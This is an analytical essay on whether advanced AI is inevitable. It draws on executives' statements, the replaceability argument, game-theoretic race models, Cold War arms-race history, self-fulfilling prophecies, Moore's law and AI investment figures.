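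Selection is a simpler explanation of how sincere people could make such convenient claims. Somebody who thinks AGI is a fantasy is unlikely to found a company to build it, and investors are unlikely to back a founder who expects to fail. The people who reach the top of the industry will therefore tend to be believers, even if they are all honest. This makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right, but it also means that critics cannot refute the claim by pointing out who benefits from it.

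### An executive who says it is not inevitable

Some executives reject the claim, or part of it. On 22 November 2026 Wang, the head of Meta's Superintelligence Labs, published a post that begins "Superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to a mathematician at Anthropic who said he had used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Other mathematicians had not yet checked the proof. Wang concluded that AI models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research.

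He also complained of "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*), meaning the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. After a hostile reaction he added, according to Lichtenberg, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." This confirms that he was describing only the default path. His position differs from that of Zuckerberg, who had written four months earlier that whether superintelligence will exist is not the question.

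TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. If he is right, the only way to keep control is not to build that kind of system. He doesn't seem to have intended that conclusion, and he didn't say that Meta would refrain from building one.

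Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the thrust of Wang's post, Common Dreams reports, but objected at once that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. Fithian proposed stopping the training of new frontier models immediately and negotiating an agreement with China.

In a second post, Wang pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model for months, and that Zuckerberg had called on all AI companies to devote the vast majority of their computing power to serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement. The delay is a small but real example of a company choosing when to release a model. If companies followed Zuckerberg's call, it would restrain the most dangerous kind of research, but Meta would sacrifice little because it makes its money from products that billions of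 people use.

### Are the warnings a form of marketing?

Wang's post raises a suspicion critics have long held about the industry's warnings. A company that says its technology might overpower humanity is also telling customers and investors that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and they may remember that better than the warning. The technology critic Paris Marx argued in September 2026 that people should treat the industry's warnings with caution and not assume the industry is the most trustworthy source on where AI is heading. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, responding to Wang, rejected the premise altogether, saying that there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the software.

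This suspicion is reasonable, but it explains some warnings better than others. Wang based his warning on what a competitor's model had achieved, which would be an unusual way to promote Meta. Marx was responding to Jacob Coxon, but Coxon had already left Anthropic and was attacking the company when he accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Hinton had also left Google before he spoke freely.

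The warnings have also drawn calls for restrictions on the industry. Within a day of Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had introduced a bill for such a ban in September, repeated the demand. An executive who welcomed the publicity and expected these efforts to fail would be taking a considerable risk.

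Executives also disagree about whether fear is good for business. Huang called predictions that AI could soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and Zuckerberg complained that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom". Both men have a lot to sell, and they evidently think reassurance helps sales more than fear does.

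## Does "if we don't build it, someone else will" justify building it?

When Hinton consoled himself that somebody else would have done his work, he was using an old argument. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that Britain could close its defence industry if it wanted to, but that the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will*, which takes the remark from The Mirror, uses it to illustrate a common way of justifying dubious actions. Philosophers discuss it as the replaceability argument, which holds that doing something harmful is excusable because someone else would do it anyway. For AI, it has three premises:

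1. If we do not build advanced AI, someone else will.
2. The result will then be no better than if we had built it.
3. An action is wrong only if it makes the result worse.

It follows that building advanced AI is not wrong. Some founders of AI companies have used a stronger version, which is open to developers who consider themselves unusually careful. These developers replace the second premise with the claim that the result would be worse without them, and conclude that they ought to build it.

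An inevitability claim supports only the first premise. Even if advanced AI is certain to arrive, the argument could still fail, because the second premise also requires that it would arrive just as soon and be just as dangerous.

### If it really made no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the third premise in a 1975 paper, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the country should not do this research but says, correctly, that another scientist would otherwise take the job. Glover observes that the same excuse would cover a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber, since somebody is always willing to do such work.

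Glover still accepts something close to the third premise. He is a consequentialist, so he judges actions by their results. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's lecture notes on the paper, explains that on his view an action that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. He replies to the scientist that actions rarely make no difference at all.

Some actions make a difference that is too small to notice. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal a different villager's lunch. A week later they return, feeling guilty, and find 100 beans on each villager's plate, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No bandit has done any villager noticeable harm, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes that when many small actions add up to a harm, each person is responsible for a share of it. An engineer who brings a dangerous AI system forward by one day can't dismiss that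 day as negligible if a thousand engineers are doing the same.

Other differences come from side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful research, which their replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against that work without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job to do it slowly and badly, and warns that someone who lies all day at work may find it hard to stop elsewhere.

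The side effects are larger when people react to how many others are doing something. Glover calls these cases spirals. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who sells gives the next a reason to sell. An AI company that enters the field may likewise persuade investors and rivals that the race is serious. But Glover admits that side effects will not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might have little influence and a strong reason to take the job.

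Bernard Williams thought that this reasoning ignores who performs the action. In his best-known example, a traveller in South America meets soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. Williams did not say that the traveller must refuse, but he denied that saving nineteen lives made the answer obvious, because people who treat their deepest moral feelings as mere inconveniences lose their integrity. Glover links this view to Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies may come to rule the world, but not through him. In Glover's opinion, people who refuse for this reason keep their own hands clean, but others will probably suffer as a result. He thinks we can admire their character and still believe they chose wrongly.

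Another objection appeals to fairness. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping a group push a car uphill because the others then have to push harder, whereas not voting burdens nobody. The Pomona College notes reply that people who care about fairness think shirking is bad even when it burdens nobody. On this view, an AI company that broke an industry pause would be acting unfairly even if the pause was about to collapse anyway.

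People often respond to the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone reasoned that way. Glover rejects this test because it can require people to ignore how others will actually behave. A state that disarmed because universal disarmament would be good might be the only one to do so, and be destroyed. Defenders of building AI also fear the consequences of abstaining alone. Glover and Williams disagree about what to do when abstaining changes nothing, but neither would excuse a developer whose abstention would make the world safer. For AI, the second premise therefore matters more than their dispute.

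### What changes when one developer stays out

When one company or person refuses to do something, others rarely replace them completely. An arms dealer who joins a market may drive down prices, so that a brutal government buys more weapons than it otherwise would. Similarly, a company that stays out of AI may change when advanced AI arrives, how many competitors are trying to build it, and how careful they are. Amodei concedes that others would build it "nearly as fast", which allows for some delay, and that delay would be valuable if safety research continued in the meantime.

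*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the effect of the number of competitors in a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

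Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team would have won with probability 1/n anyway, so the cut also costs it ε/n in extra risk. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (en)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its safety alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to 0% and 60%.

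In this version of the model, a team that drops out makes everyone safer unless a new team replaces it. One exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Extra teams can then reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

The model also gives some support to the careful developer. When every team knows how capable the others are, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a team with twice the lead can take twice the precautions. Carl Shulman, one of the model's three creators, later made a similar point about countries in a comment on *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), which argued that waiting until AGI is safe is a rational option that people seldom discuss. Shulman replied that if the United States slowed down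 without a firm international agreement, China would draw closer, and both countries would have less slack for safety work when it mattered most.

Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways this could be wrong. China might gain a large enough lead that it could be careful, it might feel less hurried and pause too, or it might slow down because it had been copying American models. Shulman thought the first two less likely. He saw some truth in the third but still expected the gap to narrow.

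Shulman's argument applies to the leading developer. If the developer in second place gives up, the leader's margin grows, so by the same reasoning the second-placed developer has a reason to stop. The argument is therefore a poor justification for starting a new company to catch up, unless the newcomer expects to take the lead and then be much more careful than the developer it overtook.

### Two payoff tables

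Developers respond to what their rivals do, but the replaceability argument treats other developers' choices as fixed. Suppose two governments each choose whether to race or hold back, and the numbers below show how good each outcome is for us. The rival faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 1 |

In this first game, the best response is to copy the rival. Let p be the probability we assign to the rival holding back. Holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Holding back is better when 4p > 1 + 2p, or when p is above one half.

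The second game differs only in that racing alone pays 5.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 5 | 1 |

Racing is now worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, always 1 more than holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the argument that AI cannot be stopped.

In these terms, claiming that AI is inevitable means claiming that p is low. In the first game, this claim can change what a government does. With p at 0.7, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.4, so the government holds back. If advisers persuade it that the rival will almost certainly build AI, and p drops to 0.2, holding back is worth 0.8 and racing 1.4. The government now races, although nothing about AI or the rival has changed. In the second game, neither this advice nor reassurance about the rival makes a difference, because the government would race anyway. To make restraint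 worthwhile, the governments would have to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states deciding whether to build superintelligence are in the first game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states act rationally to survive. If China shared these assumptions, it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, whoever commanded it would have enough power to end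 democracy at home. A state that believed all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, as long as it could trust the others not to build it.

In their illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back while its rival races (reading the unequal pairs in their table in the order that fits their definition of a trust dilemma). With these numbers, holding back is better whenever p, the probability that the rival also holds back, is above one ninth. They conclude that a state need not be nearly certain that its rival will hold back, because the more mutual restraint is worth, the less trust it requires.

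They also show how a state that fears disaster might still build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they develop it, and a 20% chance that China will develop it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China developing it to 5% would reverse the decision, but a widespread belief that China was certain to build it would make the agreement look pointless.

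The argument is persuasive to somebody who accepts every danger on Katzke and Futerman's list, but many people who favour racing do not. They think their own country would probably control superintelligence and use it well, so for them winning alone is the best outcome, as in the second game.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tried to work out when each game applies. In their model, a state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a 15% chance of catastrophe. The result depends mainly on how bad the states think a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they think it bad enough, both pause. If they think it mild enough, both race, and the temptation to race is greatest when they are nearly level. In between, there is a range where each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause, as in the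 first table. There is also a range where the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race.

They then argue that the perceived harm of losing control is rising, citing expert statements and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This argument is weaker than the model, because the polls measure what the public fears, while the model depends on what the leaders of both states fear. American polls are also little evidence of what Chinese leaders fear.

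*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, the players race however large the shared catastrophe might be. This can happen when replacement is complete. Let D be the harm from a disaster, q₁ its probability if we race, and q₂ its probability if we hold back and the rival builds AI alone. Racing then adds (q₁ − q₂) × D to the expected harm. If q₁ and q₂ are equal, D drops out of the calculation, even if it represents human extinction. If holding back makes a disaster even one percentage point less likely, a large enough D outweighs any prize. So fear of disaster can restrain a developer only if the second premise of the replaceability argument is false.

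Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts thinks people wrongly treat the fact that AI companies are racing as evidence that racing is in their interest. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but their strategy is a mistake because it can't win them a prize. She argues that this matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others, and to give up on coordination on the grounds that rivals' incentives make them immovable. She compares the companies to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

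Grace is right that we can't tell which game developers are in by watching them race, since both games allow a race. But a government in the first game should still race even if its rival is racing for a foolish reason, because a payoff of 1 is better than 0. Her image suggests a third game, in which a city is better off leaving its own horse outside whatever its neighbours do. That would be true if each horse harmed only the city that opened it. If the soldiers inside went on to conquer every city, one city's caution would be much less useful.

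Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, denied in a comment on Sharpe's essay that AI companies face a coordination problem. He argued that extinction would kill their founders and investors too, and that the main benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and new medicines, would be widely shared, so each company has good reason to weigh benefits against risks much as society would. He thinks they move fast because they believe the risk is worth taking, and that their critics disagree with them about the facts. This may well be true of some executives. But the profits and power from being first are not widely shared, and a founder who accepts a risk to his own life also accepts it for eight billion people who receive far less of the reward.

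### The reply that rivals are committed and nobody can check

People who favour racing can grant that mutual restraint would be best and still reject it. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), their case assumes, among other things, that some other actor is already racing or is likely to. There is evidence for this. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, a Chinese company, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The following month, prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, pointed to Alibaba's plan and argued that a ban in one country would give China an enormous advantage. If a rival has already built its data centres and can hide what it does inside them, there is little reason to set p above one half.

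At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. These are the preferences of the first game. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and try to explain the difficulty with a model of two firms, in which each advance raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

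If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn too slowly that the other has stopped, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the version where both would prefer to stop together, every equilibrium ends in disaster if the firms have little trust that the other is rational. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

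An executive who says that a competitor will build AI whatever anyone else does is describing the competitor as that crazy type. This is a useful warning if it is true. But if it is false and both firms believe it about each other, two rational firms can race to a disaster, even though each would have stopped to avoid it.

More information does not always help. In the same model, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because a firm may wait to see its rival stop before stopping itself. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if both know both. But those teams choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to each other. A government has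 a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is close behind, but a reason to stop if it learns that its rival has stopped.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies pacing with a second model, in which secrecy is clearly harmful. The firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and the danger depends on how far the leading AI is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and when it is high, the firms pace themselves out of self-interest. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

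Katzke and Futerman think governments could check well enough whether others are building superintelligence. Such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can spot, and verification can be imperfect if mutual restraint is worth far more than cheating. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. The objection that nobody can check is therefore serious, but its strength depends on how well inspection works, which governments can improve by funding it.

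### Two races against a misjudged rival

The United States has twice rushed to build weapons because it overestimated a rival. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb was possible and hinting that Germany might be working on one. Many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. But in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. Research continued on a small scale, but the Germans never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

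The fear was reasonable when it began. Germany had excellent physicists, the Allies could not inspect their laboratories, and being without a bomb when Hitler had one would have been far worse than the 0 it gets in the first table. If we change that 0 to −20, holding back is better only when p is above about 95%, so even a small chance of a German bomb could justify building an Allied one.

The Allies had better information about the German program before they finished their own bomb. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the Germans had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the American project only because of Germany, left when he learned around then that the Germans had given up. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then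 the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan. The American bomb also helped the Soviet Union, whose first bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of an American design that spies had passed on. A country that builds a weapon because others will build it anyway may help them build it sooner.

The "missile gap" began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. American officials and politicians feared that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States, far more than the Americans had. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting about his factories, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence reduced its estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Historians now usually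 put the number at four. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built until it had more long-range missiles than the Americans.

Khrushchev's boasts are a reason to be careful with announcements like Alibaba's, since a company seeking investors may also exaggerate its plans. But governments have also underestimated their rivals. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme.

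## Can a claim of inevitability make itself true?

Most of the Soviet missiles that Americans feared did not exist in 1961, but the American build-up probably encouraged the Soviet Union to build them in the following years. The sociologist Robert Merton had already named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton thought the belief that a war is "inevitable" could bring it about in the same way, as each country arms against the other. He warned that the prophet would then cite events as proof that he had been right from the beginning.

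With AI, the process would start when a credible person, such as the head of a frontier developer, predicts that superintelligence is coming soon. Investors who believe him supply money, and rivals who fear being left behind start their own projects. The money pays for chips, data centres and salaries, which attract skilled people and make the next advance easier. Legislators who think nobody can stop the technology put off regulating it. When better models appear, the person who made the prediction cites them as proof, and investors believe his next prediction more readily.

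Belief can't make a physically impossible machine possible, but it could plausibly affect when AI is built, what form it takes (by affecting who gets funding) and how well anyone controls it.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. A different belief would have led to a different outcome, and at least some of the people involved do not realise this. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to do so, but they know this is why, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy.

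Merton's own example, a run that ruins a solvent bank, is plausible but may describe few real cases. Biggs reviews studies of American bank runs and finds clear evidence that runs forced some sound banks to suspend withdrawals, but little evidence that they often ruined solvent ones. Most of the banks that failed in the 1930s were already in worse condition than those that survived.

### How promises turn into obligations

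Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of innovation, described in the 1990s how promises about a technology become requirements. Researchers promise a result to win support. Once funders and colleagues accept the promise, it becomes part of the field's agenda. Researchers then have to work towards it to keep their funding, and companies have to do so to keep up with each other. He later co-wrote an editorial introducing the wider field of research on such promises, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has yet demonstrated its value but somebody must keep paying for it. That describes superintelligence better than chatbots, which already have customers.

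Shared visions can also affect the form a technology takes. In a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the idea of sociotechnical imaginaries, which Barkett applied to executives' essays. American officials presented the state as keeping a dangerous technology under control, whereas South Korean governments presented nuclear power as a means of national development. Each country's policies fitted its vision. But South Korea also has very little domestic fuel, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of a vision from the effect of a fuel shortage.

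### A formula that moved prices

Finance offers better evidence, because researchers can compare a theory with prices before and after people started using it. A performative claim changes the thing it describes by being made and acted on. In *Is Economics Performative?*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of performativity. He calls it "generic" when people in a market use an economic theory, and "effective" when using the theory makes a difference. He calls the effect "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if it brings the market closer to the theory, and "counterperformativity" if it moves the market further away. Counterperformativity is close to what Merton called a suicidal prophecy.

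His example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a set price. (This Merton is the sociologist's son.) When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, one trader found prices 30 to 40% above the model's. Traders who trusted the model sold options priced above its values and bought those priced below them, which pushed prices towards the model. Fischer Black, one of its creators, sold traders printed sheets of the model's prices for up to $300 a month. Between 1976 and 1978, options that differed only in the price at which the holder could buy the stock typically traded within about 2% of the model's values.

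Option prices fit the model until the stock market crash of October 1987 and have departed from it systematically ever since. Under the model's assumptions, a fall of that size had a probability of about 10^-160. Some investors had been using the theory to protect their portfolios by selling as prices fell. This may have made the crash worse, though MacKenzie acknowledges that nobody can prove it.

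Prices evidently did not have to fit the formula as well as they did before 1987. But MacKenzie also denies that just any formula would have done as well if important people had recommended it. Other traders could have made easy profits by betting against a bad formula, and their bets would soon have pulled prices away from it.

Critics think performativity explains too little. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, points out that markets consist of things people do, so in a trivial sense people "perform" every theory they use. Ortmann (2026), in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, cannot separate generic from effective performativity, since a trader who switches to a new model has already changed the market a little. Organizations and Markets' *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) calls "counterperformativity" a convenient label for predictions that failed. That would be a serious problem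 if MacKenzie did not independently describe the trades through which the model would have affected prices.

The critics' point applies to AI too. Talk of inevitability surely has some effects, so showing this would prove very little. The interesting claim is the Barnesian one, that such talk makes AI harder to stop or makes it arrive sooner.

### Moore's law

The best-known case from technology is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. If a chip starts with N₀ transistors and the number doubles every T years, then after t years it has

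N = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years would give about 77 billion, and Apple's largest laptop chip of 2021 had 57 billion.

The chip industry had turned Moore's observation into a schedule. From the early 1990s, the American Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps that set out what each future generation of chips would require and when. Suppliers needed to coordinate, because a company that makes lenses for printing circuits gains little by preparing for smaller circuits unless the makers of chemicals, measuring tools and chip factories will be ready at about the same time. The roadmaps gave them all a common date and listed problems that nobody yet knew how to solve. Every company could also see from them how fast its competitors were likely to move. Moore came to describe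 his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Physics made the schedule possible. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in proportion, a given area of chip uses about as much power as before. Engineers could therefore make transistors smaller, cheaper and faster without making the chip hotter. This relationship broke down in the mid-2000s. Intel had expected its Pentium 4 design to reach 10 gigahertz, but it stopped at 3.8, and in 2004 the company cancelled the planned successor, which ran too hot. Intel could still add more transistors to its chips, but its confidence and money were not enough to keep making them switch faster.

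Investment also had to grow. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC bought shares in ASML, a Dutch company, to help it finish the machines they would need for later generations of chips. The doubling stayed steady partly because the industry was willing to spend so much to sustain it.

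Moore's law is strong evidence that a shared expectation can organise an industry, though nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without it. It doesn't quite meet Biggs's definition, because the engineers knew they were making the prediction come true. In this they were more like British drivers than frightened depositors. So exposing a prophecy as self-fulfilling may not end it if the people involved want to continue.

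### Spending on AI

AI developers have an observation similar to Moore's. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that a language model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers use more compute. They found that error was roughly proportional to C^-0.05, where C is compute, so ten times the compute reduced error by about 11%. Investors can use this pattern to estimate what they will get for their money. But the pattern includes no dates, and better models follow only if somebody pays for the compute.

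Companies have been investing heavily in AI. Meta's capital spending rose from about $28 billion in 2023 to $39 billion in 2024 and $72 billion in 2025, and by October 2026 it expected to spend at least $135 billion that year. In 2025 it also set up a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to fund about $27 billion of data-centre construction in Louisiana. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. SoftBank's Masayoshi Son, one of the boldest forecasters of advanced AI, was now helping to fund what he had predicted.

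Power companies have to plan around these expectations. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds had used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of world consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 by 2030. If a utility accepts such a projection and builds power stations because of it, the projected data centres become easier to run.

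Figures from the research institute Epoch AI give a rough idea of how much spending matters. In 2024 it estimated that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At 4.5-fold growth in compute, each dollar bought about 4.5 / 2.4 ≈ 1.9 times as much compute as the year before. With flat budgets, a hundredfold increase in compute would have taken a little over seven years (log 100 / log 1.9) instead of about three. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates cover different sets of models and chips would probably have improved more slowly with fewer buyers. But it suggests that decisions to spend more have had a large effect on timing.

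It is much harder to say how many of those decisions came from a belief in inevitability. Investors had also seen each generation of models outperform the last and customers pay to use them, so a person who thought AGI was merely possible might have made the same investments.

In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw more risk in being too slow. Suppose missing out on superintelligence would cost a company ten times as much as building data centres it turned out not to need. If p is the probability that superintelligence is coming soon, building is worthwhile when 10p > 1 − p, which means when p is above about 9%. An executive who reasons like this will spend almost as if superintelligence were certain, even if he privately doubts it.

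Biggs gives a similar explanation for bank runs. A depositor who withdraws needlessly loses little, while one who waits too long can lose everything. In the 1920s, when some American states insured deposits and others did not, insurance roughly halved the number of bank suspensions that regulators attributed to runs. Insurance worked by making it safe to wait. By the same logic, an agreement that protected companies or countries from being overtaken might do more to slow AI than persuading them that the prophecy is false.

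There is less evidence that regulators wait. Doubts like Senator Blumenthal's about whether a pause would happen could discourage legislators from proposing one, but the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, in the middle of the boom. Predictions of disaster can also prompt people to prevent it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on the existential risks of AI, call AI catastrophe scenarios "highly performative" and say that they already influence policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023, and that a safety organisation helped to draft a California bill on catastrophic risks. The influence had limits, since the governor rejected that bill. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil regret this influence because they consider many of the scenarios poorly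 supported and a distraction from present harms.

### Do people accept what they think is certain?

Claims of inevitability might also reduce opposition to AI by changing what people want. Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost tested this idea outside AI in a 2002 paper on "sour grapes" and "sweet lemons". Just before the American presidential election of 2000, they gave 288 people a survey that described either George W. Bush or Al Gore as more or less likely to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. People with no party loyalty did not. In a second study, 203 students who read about possible changes in tuition fees also adjusted their preferences to what seemed likely when the change was large enough to matter to them.

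Later research found that people's reactions to a restriction depend on whether it is certain. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012) told people that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Those who read that the new limits were definitely coming viewed them more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who read that the limits would probably come, but might not, viewed them less favourably. People seem to accept a restriction they cannot avoid and resent one they might still prevent. If this carries over to AI, "inevitable" and "very likely" could have opposite effects on public opinion.

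Laurin (2018) then examined what happens when an expected change arrives. In three field studies, she surveyed people shortly before and after San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in certain places, and Donald Trump took office in 2017. In each case people viewed the new situation more favourably just after it began, although they had known it was coming. Ontario smokers even remembered their past smoking differently. Before the ban they said they had done about 15% of it in the places concerned, and afterwards they said about 8%.

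Her results suggest that people adjust partly when a change is forecast and further once it happens. All these studies measured attitudes or memories over a short period. They did not test whether people stopped campaigning or changed how they voted or invested.

There appears to be no well-known experiment of this kind about AI, though one would not be difficult to run. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that AGI is certain to arrive, another that it is likely, and a third that it depends on political decisions, then measure support for regulation and willingness to write to a legislator. Until then, the idea that talk of inevitability makes the public give up on controlling AI remains a reasonable guess. The speed-limit study gives some reason to expect the reverse from people who hear the claim and don't believe it.

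### Confident predictions that failed

MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) proposed a "law of self-fulfilling prophecy", which holds that a technological trend is likely to become unavoidable once everybody believes it is. Nuclear power is a good test. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said he expected people's children to enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter", though some historians think he meant nuclear fusion. The commission had money, prestige and political support, and by the early 1970s it expected about 1,000 American reactors by the end of the century. Utilities ordered around 250 and cancelled nearly half of them. In 2000 the country had just over 100 reactors.

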